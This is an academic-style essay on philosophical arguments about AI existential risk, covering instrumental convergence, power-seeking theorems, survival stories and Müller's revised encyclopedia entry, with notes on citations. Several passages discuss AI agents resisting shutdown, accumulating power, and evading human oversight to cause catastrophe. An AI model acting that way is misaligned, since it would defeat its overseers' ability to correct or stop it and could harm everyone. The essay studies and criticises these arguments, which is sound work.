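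Thorstad tested a more advanced system, GPT-4o, on an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked about the tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't take such instructions as literally as Russell's machine does, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system can know the right answer and still not act on it. Dung had relied on the same distinction to defend the orthogonality thesis.

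### Counting the ways to stay switched on

In a 2021 paper, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues defend convergence more formally. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down for good or enter either of two rooms, where it can move between several states. Of all the possible ways to shuffle the agent's rewards among the states, more favour entering a room than shutting down, because the rooms give the agent more to choose from. Turner and colleagues infer that agents will generally resist shutdown, and conjecture that they will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

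Thorstad replies that an agent might resist shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. He also adds Dreamland to the example, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. If so, developers have an easy way to make dangerous systems safe. But a sensible agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and not go there, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent will do.

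His other example is a man who helps an old woman across the street. The man could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of those crimes. But his upbringing did much to make him kind, so his kindness isn't luck. Thorstad expects training to do something similar for a superintelligence. This is a fair objection to treating every shuffle as equally likely, but it doesn't show that training will work well enough, which people who worry about alignment doubt.

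### Agents with random desires

Turner and colleagues studied a particular kind of agent and environment. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks a more general question about an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given a choice between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When Sia has more options or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds that it is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

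Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends once it takes one. It will stop on the first day only if it likes that prize best. The chance of that is one in five, so it will probably wait. But a bias towards further choices isn't the same as a bias towards staying alive. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, while declining to play ends the game, the same bias can make Sia more likely to play.

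Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence, and calls the convergence thesis "mostly false". He takes Bostrom to have argued that "the default outcome" of building superintelligence is existential catastrophe, although Bostrom's phrase was "a plausible default outcome". Gallow acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom hedges most of his claims and never explicitly formulates a careful argument for this one. Gallow's finding of only three weak biases does more to undermine the claim that catastrophe will normally happen than the claim that it is plausible.

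Critics of instrumental convergence still usually target Bostrom's wording. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and that two existing accounts don't support a dangerous version of the thesis. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow had found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, so critics disagree about which parts of the thesis fail.

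Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replied to Gallow and to Thorstad's working paper. Tarsney treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about. If one path offers every option that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, because it can't do worse there and may do better. Survival usually fits this pattern, since a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has. Free information fits it too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

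Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents will prefer. With three possible outcomes, his proof compares these two paths:

- On one path, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other two at 50 per cent each.
- On the other, it can raise any one outcome to 60 per cent, which leaves the other two at 20 per cent each.

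An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the others prefers to rule that outcome out, because this gives it a 100 per cent chance of a good result instead of 80. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, because this gives it a 60 per cent chance of getting what it wants instead of 50. Predicting which path a random agent will take requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

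The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. An agent with nearly any goal would then have reason to seek that power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would be very costly. This reintroduces something close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which Carlsmith's argument did not require. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little help in predicting how AI systems will behave if many of them keep each other in check.

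For a system that could take over, then, Tarsney's result supports something like Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if the system's goals are random or nearly random, but he doesn't argue that they will be. Thorstad, in a 2026 paper that doesn't mention Tarsney's, denies that trained systems have such goals. Bales and colleagues had advised both sides in 2024 to pay more attention to the goals that AI systems are likely to have, and neither Gallow's results nor Tarsney's establish what those are.

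### Doubts about the explosion

Thorstad also criticises the other standard argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he argues that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of it rest on growth assumptions without enough support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the hypothesis is that AI will take years or months at most to become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. Chalmers's premises allow decades for that step, so evidence against an intelligence explosion within months doesn't refute the argument as he stated it, though it may refute Bostrom's fast takeoff.

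Part of Thorstad's case is that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and protein prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

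Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, though, as with chess ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead should score about a hundred. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had conceded that his argument would work on some scales of intelligence and fail on others, and the same is true of this objection. Thorstad's paper also predates AI systems that do a substantial share of AI research, so the past effects of better hardware may be a poor guide to what such systems can add.

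Dung's argument, like Carlsmith's, doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so it would survive even a complete refutation of the singularity hypothesis.

### Survival stories and slow decline

Other philosophers have moved away from the standard premises. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of four survival stories, one of these premises turns out to be false:

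- Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Humanity dies out only if all four stories fail. A reader who gives each story a 50 per cent chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones failed, puts the risk at about 6 per cent. Nate Soares had objected to Carlsmith that survival requires many things to go right, but here one success is enough. Adding a fifth story would lower the estimate further, so a long list of stories can make disaster look unlikely for the same reason that a long list of premises can.

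Convergence matters to the story about goals, though it isn't one of the two premises. A critic suggested that it may not push AI systems as far as the argument supposes. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that alignment would have to hold for thousands of years, and that over that long even ordinary nation states run a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe. This period is much longer than Carlsmith's or Dung's, which makes any safeguard harder to rely on.

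Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether an existential catastrophe has to be a takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts "decisive" risk, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions through many smaller, connected harms, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. This doesn't require any machine to seek power over humanity, so Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to convergence don't apply. The difficult step for a defender of the accumulative view is to explain why the collapse would be irreversible, since societies have recovered from wars and plagues.

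## 2024 to 2026: the rewritten Stanford entry and the newer handbooks

Vincent Müller cited several of these papers when he rewrote his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. The encyclopedia's *New in this Archive* (2026) dates the revision to 27 March 2026. Müller replaced "Singularity", the last of ten themes in the old text, with "Superintelligence & Existential Risk", which comes eighth, ahead of politics and policy.

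| Subject | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the argument | None | Two numbered steps |
| Chalmers | "A common version" | The version "now used more commonly" |
| Orthogonality thesis | Loose paraphrase | Bostrom's full wording |
| Instrumental convergence | No mention | Name and short explanation |
| Whether intelligence is a single quantity | Müller's main objection | No mention |
| Müller and Cannon's objection | Not yet in print | One sentence |
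| Control of a superintelligence | Separate subsection | One paragraph, mostly on alignment |
| Acting on tiny chances of huge losses | No mention | One paragraph |

### A "classic narrative" in two steps

In the revised entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller describes a two-step "classic narrative" about long-term risk. In the first step, AI surpasses human intelligence and, after a sharp break, its development is out of human control. In the second, massive harm, possibly including human extinction, then has "significant probability". Optimists such as Ray Kurzweil and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accept the first step and expect a good outcome. Pessimists such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky think the risk follows from that step.

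This is clearer than anything in the 2020 text, and it separates two disagreements that people often treat as one. But the first step contains three claims: that superintelligence will arrive, that it will bring a sharp break, and that people will lose control. Chalmers argued only that it will arrive. Someone who expects machines to overtake people gradually has to reject Müller's first step, yet Carlsmith argued that gradual progress could be dangerous too. "Follows" is also too strong a word for Bostrom's argument, which relies on his two theses and a claim about one project's lead to get from superintelligence to extinction.

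Müller gives the first step more support than before. He writes that since about 2010 computing power has grown faster than Kurzweil predicted, because computation became cheaper and investment rose. Systems have passed many benchmarks, and estimates of when AI might reach professional human ability have changed. Elsewhere in the entry he says that most predictions about AI in the last five years were too low.

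However, the 2026 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats an error that had been corrected in the archived 2020 text. The 2020 text correctly says that the 30 doubling steps in Müller's puzzle cover almost three times the distance to the Moon. The 2026 text says they only reach the Moon, perhaps because Müller worked from an older copy. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it is unfortunate in a passage about how people underestimate exponential growth.

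In the 2026 entry, Müller says that Chalmers's version of the argument is now the more commonly used one, and cites only Chalmers's own paper for this. He gives it no more space than before and still states none of its premises. In 2020 he at least explained in his own words that superintelligent systems would quickly improve themselves or develop still more intelligent ones. In 2026 that idea appears only in the quotation from Good. A newcomer learns that Chalmers wrote about intelligence instead of computing power, but not that his argument depends on machines designing better machines.

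### Bostrom's theses, closer to his own words

The treatment of the orthogonality thesis improved the most. In 2020, Müller wrote that arguments for risk treat rationality and morality as "entirely independent dimensions". He now quotes both sentences of Bostrom's 2012 statement, which replaces "rationality" with Bostrom's "intelligence" and restores the qualifiers "more or less" and "in principle". The quotation also includes the phrase "freely vary", which Bostrom left out of his 2014 book.

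Müller doesn't mention that Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction and planning, so a reader may still think the orthogonality thesis is about wisdom. He also introduces the quotation as Bostrom's way of saying that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence, but the thesis is stronger than that. A philosopher could agree that a superintelligence might be selfish, yet reject the thesis because they think it would never devote itself to paperclips.

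The rewritten entry includes instrumental convergence for the first time. Müller explains that even a program with a fairly harmless goal, such as making paperclips or playing chess well, would become dangerous once it realised that acquiring resources would help. In 2020 he had used the same two examples, along with King Midas, to illustrate wishes with unforeseen results. He has now dropped Midas, and his new use of the other two is much closer to what Bostrom and Omohundro meant. But he moves from what would help a machine to what it would do, and then to catastrophe, in a single sentence. Thorstad criticises the literature for failing to separate these claims.

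Müller cites the *Philosophy Compass* survey and Gallow for the term itself, but not Bostrom, who named the thesis in the article that Müller quotes a few lines later. Gallow is an odd choice because he concluded that the thesis is mostly false, and a reader who doesn't look up the reference will probably take him for a supporter.

With both theses in place, a reader can piece together most of Bostrom's case from one section of the encyclopedia, which was impossible in 2020. Müller doesn't put it into premises, but it would go roughly like this:

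1. AI will become superintelligent, and people will lose control of it.
2. A superintelligence could have more or less any final goal.
3. Acquiring resources would help with many goals, including harmless-sounding ones.
4. A superintelligence would have the power to end human existence.
5. So existential catastrophe has a significant probability.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 is about what is possible. The argument needs some reason to expect a bad goal before it can conclude that the probability is significant. Bostrom's reason was that simple, pointless goals are easier to install than good ones. Carlsmith's was that safe systems may be much harder to build than dangerous ones that developers still want to deploy. Müller gives neither reason. He writes that alignment raises technical and philosophical questions, but not that developers are likely to get it wrong.

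What he offers instead is puzzling. The details of the second step, he writes, seem to involve orthogonality and the view that AI is close to general human ability. How close it is affects when a catastrophe might happen, and has little to do with whether superintelligence would cause one. A few paragraphs later, Müller himself writes that it doesn't really matter whether the event comes in 3 years, 30 or 3000. (In 2020 the shortest period in that sentence was 30 years.)

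### One-sentence summaries

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller gives most of the recent papers a sentence or less, and some of his summaries differ from what the papers argue. The strangest case is his own article with Michael Cannon. He writes that they argued that orthogonality and instrumental convergence together imply two notions of intelligence, but the article paired orthogonality with the singularity claim.

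The difference matters because only the singularity claim brought in general intelligence. Instrumental convergence is about finding means to an end, so it needs only instrumental intelligence, as orthogonality does. The encyclopedia's version of the objection is therefore weaker than the one they published. Müller cites Leonard Dung's defence of orthogonality as a counterargument but omits Olle Häggström's direct reply to the article.

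Müller's summary similarly distorts Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. He cites her for the point that the danger depends on whether superintelligence arrives abruptly or incrementally. But her accumulative risk doesn't require superintelligence, and she was offering it as an alternative to that narrative.

Müller represents Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne better. He reports their view that people who dismiss destruction scenarios are relying on "survival stories" that are just as speculative. This is fair, but he leaves out the structure of their argument, in which humanity survives if any one of the stories comes true. Without that structure, the reader can't see how to get from the stories to an estimate of the risk.

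The entry gives critics of the singularity less space than it did in 2020, although there are now more of them. The 2020 version explained one weak objection, that there may be no single scale of intelligence. Müller has removed it, along with his remark that nobody had investigated the assumptions of the singularity narrative in detail. Thorstad's article against the singularity hypothesis makes a stronger objection, but the new version doesn't explain it. It only cites the article in brackets, as one of three works on whether current AI is heading for a singularity.

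### Low probabilities and the mainstream

Müller adds that discussion of existential risk is often "wedded" to fanaticism, the view that a huge but improbable benefit outweighs a moderate, reasonably certain one. Given a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion, a fanatic takes the gamble because it saves 10,000 people on average, though it will almost certainly save nobody.

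The worry about fanaticism is reasonable when someone argues from a minuscule chance of extinction. It doesn't apply so easily to Carlsmith, whose later estimate was above 10 per cent, because a person doesn't have to be a fanatic to worry about a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Müller's closing argument, which he kept from 2020, does work with very low probabilities. He argues that philosophers who reject the case for existential risk might be wrong, so the discussion is still justified. That isn't fanaticism either, because discussing a risk takes few resources.

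The paragraph replaces a complaint in the 2020 text that writers on existential risk seldom connect it to the general ethics of risk. Müller now cites three recent papers on fanaticism, so he evidently thinks the connection has improved. He also warns that too much caution has drawbacks, as does too much risk-taking, and cites a 2026 chapter of his own.

Müller treats the subject more favourably than he used to. In 2020 he presented it as a philosophically interesting question whether the singularity is just a "myth", as Luciano Floridi and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia held. In 2026 he describes the same two works as earlier contributions that tried to stop the discussion. He writes that the discussion has moved to the mainstream and that avoiding existential risk has become a common theme in major AI companies. His source is a campaigning essay in which Anthony Aguirre argues for closing "the gates"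 to superintelligence. Müller also reports that some of the debate is moving away from superintelligence towards AI risk in general. Both may be true, if companies have taken up the older argument just as some researchers have begun to move away from it.

The entry's closing note lists slogans from the history of AI. Müller still attributes one of them to Bostrom's 2014 book, but has changed its wording from "AI may kill us all" to "AI may well kill us all".

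### What Müller left out

One of the harmless cuts is the 2020 text's speculation that intelligent species might regularly discover AI and destroy themselves, which would help to explain why nobody has found signs of life elsewhere. Astronomers and philosophers call such an obstacle a "great filter". The idea did not fit Bostrom's argument well, because a machine that wipes out its makers to collect resources should go on collecting them, and might be easier to spot from a distance than its makers were.

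The rewritten entry also no longer cites Stuart Armstrong's defence of orthogonality. The citation was misleading, since Armstrong had allowed for exceptions that Müller's 2020 wording ruled out. But Armstrong's paper was the longest early defence of the thesis, and the short article by Dung that replaces it covers much less.

The old version also cited John Danaher's 2015 article, which put Bostrom's case into three premises, but Müller used it only for the question of whether people can know the ways of an omniscient being. The new version cites neither Danaher's article nor Vold and Harris's chapter, even though Müller wrote the opening chapter of the handbook that contains the latter. Of the three numbered versions of Bostrom's argument, the new bibliography lists only Müller's own article with Cannon.

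The revised entry doesn't cite Carlsmith either. The 2020 version came out before his report, so only the revision could have included it. The encyclopedia's preference for refereed work doesn't explain the omission, because a peer-reviewed version had appeared in an Oxford collection in 2025. Timing doesn't explain it well, since the entry cites other works from 2025 and 2026, some of them forthcoming. The separate list of internet resources was also open to preprints, and Müller put the *International AI Safety Report* and a large survey of AI researchers there.

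Lack of space is more plausible. Existential risk is one of ten subjects in the entry, and a reader can find Carlsmith through the *Philosophy Compass* survey. His argument also fits poorly in a section organised around superintelligence and a sharp break, since it assumes neither. The omission is understandable, but Müller doesn't explain it, and nothing in the entry shows whether he had any of these reasons in mind. Readers are left with a case for catastrophe that lacks any account of why developers would build and release dangerous systems, which is the subject of Carlsmith's second and third premises.

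In the same revision, Müller doubts that AI ethics as a whole, which runs from privacy to robots in care homes, has "canonical works" yet. He is more confident about existential risk, where he writes of a "classic narrative" and "classic arguments". Good, Kurzweil, Chalmers, Bostrom and Omohundro keep much the same roles in both versions of the section. Existential risk therefore seems to have acquired a canon, at least in Müller's account.

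The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *What's New* (2026) lists no further revision of the entry between mid-August and mid-November, though the entry may change again. It does list a new October entry by Claus Beisbart on the epistemology of AI.

### One author in many handbooks

Müller's influence extends well beyond the encyclopedia. According to the bibliography of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he edited the special issue of *Minds and Machines* in which Bostrom published the two theses in 2012. He also edited the journal issue containing the 2014 article by Omohundro that he cites for the chess program. The newer handbooks include several chapters by him:

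- Nathalie Smuha's *Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has his overview of the philosophy of AI. In the encyclopedia he cites it on whether current AI is heading for a singularity.
- Martin Hähnel and Regina Müller's *A Companion to Applied Philosophy of AI* (2025), from Wiley-Blackwell, has his chapter on AI systems whose workings nobody can follow.
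- *The Routledge Handbook of the Ethics of Human Enhancement* (2024) has a chapter by him and Alexandre Erler on using AI to augment human intelligence.

Someone who consults the encyclopedia and then the Cambridge handbook for a second opinion will therefore find the same philosopher in both. This isn't improper, since editors naturally invite people who know the field, but agreement between two overviews may reflect only one person's view. A correction in one place also doesn't reach the others. Müller's chapter in the *Routledge Social Science Handbook of AI* has the sentence about "entirely independent dimensions", and revising the encyclopedia can't change a printed book.

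These chapters give little evidence of how the rest of each volume treats existential risk. Evidence is also limited for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), edited by Justin Bullock and six colleagues. Müller calls it the basic handbook on AI policy and cites it in his section on policy, but not in the one on existential risk.

David Gunkel's *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Edward Elgar, 2024), by contrast, lists 21 chapters after the introduction, and none of their titles mentions superintelligence or existential risk. There are chapters on killer robots, colonialism, disability, Buddhism and the environment. The publisher advertises the book as championing traditions that the field usually neglects, so a chapter on Bostrom would have been a surprising choice. John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm, who covered the singularity in the Internet Encyclopedia of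 Philosophy, both contributed, Gordon on machine ethics and Nyholm on what the ethics of AI is. Either chapter might touch on the risk argument even though its title doesn't mention it.

### A debate book without the debate

*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, is the volume with the most room for AI existential risk. It belongs to a series that Wiley describes as pairs of opposing essays for students and teachers. An argument set out in premises would suit that format, since one contributor could defend a premise and another attack it.

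The book has no heading on whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Five of its 29 chapters come under "Value Alignment, The Control Problem, and AI Risks", and the editors divide them between three questions: whether we can solve the alignment problem, whether alignment could guarantee control, and whether AI ethics and AI safety are friends or foes. The first two matter most to someone who already suspects that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous. The first question has only one chapter, and so no opposing essay. In that chapter, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what it would be like to align humans with ants.

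Shea (2026), in a review of *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the other four. Kasirzadeh sorts alignment into generic, formal and empirical kinds, and distinguishes perfectionist standards of success from satisficing ones, which require only a good enough result. Roman Yampolskiy uses thought experiments to suggest that aligning a superintelligence may be nearly impossible. If he is right, he has supplied some of the missing support for the claim that an advanced machine would have bad goals. A critic can accept his conclusion and still doubt that anyone will build such a machine, or that it would seek power over people.

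Häggström and Müller both write on the last of the three questions. In 2021 they had disagreed about whether the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, the kind of dispute the series is meant to present, but here they discuss how people who worry about long-term catastrophe should get along with people who work on present harms. Shea reports that both want some kind of balance and that how to reach it remains a difficult problem. He describes the exchanges in this part of the book as "sometimes-indirect".

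Bostrom's paperclip maximizer appears in a later part of the book, on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Parisa Moosavi argues that a machine without feelings has no moral status, however capable it is, because its ends are as "derivative" as those people assign to any other artefact. The maximizer aims to make paperclips only because somebody gave it that goal. Gordon replies that her view risks overlooking beings with real moral value. Bostrom had used the machine to show that great intelligence could serve a pointless goal. Moosavi uses it to ask whether having such a goal gives the machine any moral claim on us, and her argument does not involve the risk that it would turn the Earth into paperclips.

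## What citations show and what they cannot show

Parisa Moosavi uses Bostrom's paperclip maximizer to ask whether machines have moral status. A citation of Bostrom in a chapter like hers adds as much to his total as one in a chapter about human extinction. Citation totals show that people use a text, but not which argument they took from it or whether they agreed with it. Finding that out requires reading the sentences around the citations.

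### Counting citations of Chalmers

In August 2026 the Australian National University's page for Chalmers's 2010 paper listed 427 citations. The figure comes from SciVal, an analysis tool that draws on Scopus, a large database of academic publications. That is about 27 citations a year, though an average can't show whether interest in the paper is growing.

A fair ranking of Chalmers, Bostrom and Carlsmith would need citation counts taken from one database on the same day, because databases differ in what they cover. Scopus mostly covers journals, books and conference papers. Much of the discussion of Carlsmith's argument took place in forum posts and commissioned reviews, so his Scopus total would probably understate how many people have used his six premises.

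Even the figure for Chalmers is hard to interpret. The university's record gives the journal's volume and page numbers, but its abstract begins "This chapter" and calls the text "a widely discussed piece". That would be an odd description of a newly published paper, so the abstract presumably belongs to a reprint. The paper has been reprinted at least twice, in Susan Schneider's anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* and in Uziel Awret's 2016 book. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists Awret's reprint separately, with 70 citations in February 2025. Chalmers (2014) is an excerpt from the same paper, republished in *Mind Uploading*. It covers transferring a person's mind to a computer, so people who cite it are not citing the part about an intelligence explosion.

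Adding 427 and 70 would probably count some works twice. The same problem arises with citations of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, John Danaher found little difference between the arguments in the 2012 article and the 2014 book, so an author who wants to mention the thesis can cite either. If 100 papers cite the article and 300 cite the book, including 60 that cite both, the two counts add up to 400, but only 340 papers cite at least one of the works.

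Many of the 340 might not be about the thesis. In the existential risk section of his 2026 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vincent Müller cites Bostrom's book on what would happen after a singularity, other routes to superintelligence, the orthogonality thesis, and the problem of control. A long book gives people more reasons to cite it than an article about two theses does, so the book would probably have the higher total even if everyone thought the article stated the theses better.

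Criticism also adds to a paper's citation total, so a journal can raise that total by inviting critics to respond. In his reply to the symposium on his paper, Chalmers (2012) thanked the people who wrote 26 contributions. If all 26 cited the paper and SciVal counted every one, the symposium supplied about 6 per cent of the 427 citations. Many of the contributors wrote by invitation, and some were outright sceptics.

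### Reasons for citing

The PhilPapers record for the reprint of Chalmers lists a few of the works that cite it. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* tries to refute the argument. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* is about whether to gamble on tiny chances of enormous benefits. A third work, by Christian List, compares AI systems with groups that act as agents. Judging by their subjects, only Thorstad's needs to discuss Chalmers's premises in much detail, but each adds one to the citation count.

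Müller cites Chalmers twice in the same section of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The first citation is for the version of the singularity argument that deals with intelligence instead of computing power. The second, alongside a citation of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, follows a remark about Kantian traditions in which more rational beings understand morality better. Chalmers discusses that view but leans towards David Hume's opposing one, so a reader who sees only the citation will credit him with a position he thought less likely. Müller's 2020 text contains the same reference.

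The table compares how seven reference works use Chalmers and Bostrom.

| Reference work | Chalmers | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Cambridge handbook (2014) | Not cited | Book recommended for further reading |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AI (2018) | Argument rebuilt without its qualifiers | Conclusion about extinction quoted |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ethics of AI (2020) | Named, premises not given | Orthogonality paraphrased |
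| Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) | Named only | Paperclip example paraphrased |
| Vold and Harris, Oxford handbook (2021) | Named as coming close to an explicit argument | Argument rebuilt in premises |
| Bales and colleagues, *Philosophy Compass* (2024) | Premises restated, with a weaker AI+ | Power-seeking and rapid progress paraphrased |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ethics of AI (2026) | Named, premises not given | Orthogonality quoted in full |

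Only two of the seven works present Chalmers's premises, and both alter them in some way. A column for Carlsmith would be mostly empty because several of these works came out before his report. Bales and his co-authors cite him, but Müller's 2026 entry, the only later work in the table, does not.

The text of a reference work can also change after someone cites it. Müller posted a public draft of his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in October 2019, published the entry about six months later, and rewrote it in 2026. It is correct to cite the 2020 version for the phrase "entirely independent dimensions", but a reader won't find the phrase in the current entry. To check the citation, the reader has to know that the encyclopedia keeps its old editions.

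That phrase may show how wording passes from one text to another. Bostrom's 2012 statement of the orthogonality thesis doesn't contain the word "independent", but the abstract of Armstrong's 2013 paper, which Müller cited together with Bostrom, summarises the thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other". Bostrom's book also has "independent variables", so Armstrong isn't the only possible source. If Müller did take the word from the abstract, he was repeating Armstrong's summary of Bostrom, and in the next sentence Armstrong promised to defend only a narrower version of the thesis.

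Citation counts miss some of the influence of these arguments. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh 2025) reviews the possible causes of human extinction, from asteroids to engineered viruses. Its section on AI describes a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets round it, and does something that kills everyone because it is indifferent to whether people survive. This is very close to Bostrom's reasoning about instrumental goals, but ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Stuart Russell for the passage. He cites Bostrom near the start of the review, for the definition of existential risk.

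Teaching shows up even less in citation counts. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame use "AI" to mean human-level general intelligence, as Chalmers did, and then introduce the view that an intelligence explosion would follow if AI is possible. Students who learn the argument there add to those counts only if they later publish work that cites it.

### The missing end of Good's sentence

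Readers can follow I. J. Good's best-known sentence through many works. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition matters because people faced with a machine that isn't docile may urgently need another invention to stop it.

Chalmers (2010) quoted Good on his first page and put a full stop after "make", with no ellipsis to mark the cut. These writers stopped at the same place:

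- Awret, in his 2012 introduction to the symposium on Chalmers's paper.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.
- The author of *BOOK DRAFT*, part of an unfinished book called *Ethics and Superintelligence*.
- John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Bostrom's 2014 book contains the whole sentence, and so do both versions of Müller's entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so Müller did not restore the proviso in 2026.

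Scholars of old manuscripts use shared mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which, since two people rarely make the same strange mistake by chance. The cut in Good's sentence is weaker evidence of copying. The sentence is grammatical and punchier if it ends at "make", so two writers could easily have stopped there independently.

The case for copying is stronger where there is other evidence of it. Awret was introducing Chalmers's paper, so he certainly had access to it. *BOOK DRAFT* includes the quotation shortly before saying it will borrow Chalmers's terminology. Gordon and Nyholm's source is less clear. They list Chalmers's paper in their references, but they also relied on Müller's entry, which gives the complete sentence. Their version has a comma after "Thus" that appears in neither Good nor Chalmers. They may have copied the shorter version from somewhere else, or shortened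 the sentence themselves.

The proviso was probably cut because people quote the memorable part and stop, not because anyone wanted to play down the danger. MIRI's work is about the dangers of advanced AI, so its staff had every reason to keep a warning from 1965. Chalmers also had little need for the proviso at that point, because he was introducing the argument that an explosion would happen and dealt with control later. The omission does more harm in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the quotation leads into a discussion of existential risk.

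An article on Gizmodo also complained that writers almost always leave out the proviso and the opening line of Good's paper, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. These omissions hide how mixed Good's attitude was.

Even the "complete" quotations aren't exact. A blog post, *Good 1964*, includes a short bracket in which Good refers readers to three other texts, just after the words about human intelligence falling far behind. Chalmers, Awret, Bostrom, Müller, and Gordon and Nyholm all omit the bracket without an ellipsis. Omitting reference numbers is normal and doesn't affect the argument, but it makes the idea look as though it first appeared in 1965, without earlier sources.

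### Page 416

A wrong page number could serve as a similar tracer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu quote Bostrom's conclusion that humanity could easily become extinct, and cite page 416 of his book. Going by Müller's page references, the orthogonality thesis, in the seventh chapter, is on pages 105 to 109, and the discussion of the control problem, in the ninth, begins on page 127. The quoted passage is near the start of the eighth chapter, so it must be between pages 109 and 127. Unless Bringsjord and Govindarajulu used an edition with different page numbers, 416 is almost certainly a slip for 116.

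It is unclear whether anyone has copied the wrong page number. An author who cites page 416 for the same words very probably took them from the encyclopedia without opening the book. But an author could also copy the quotation and then look up the correct page, so finding no copies of the error wouldn't show that everyone had read Bostrom.

### Mapping a whole field

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, on 3 July 2024 and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. They then read titles and abstracts to identify each group's subject, and removed groups that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, for instance about a patient's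 illness. Ten groups remained. One is about AI, others are about subjects such as pandemics and climate change, and one, called Foundations, contains the key early texts.

The method gives a shared source less weight the more documents cite it. If 500 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's book, it adds only 1/500 to the link between any two of them, whereas a report cited by just two documents adds 1/2 to their link. This weighting is sensible for finding research communities, because a source that everyone cites doesn't help distinguish them. But it also means that the clusters provide little evidence of which arguments have become standard, since the most widely cited texts get the least weight.

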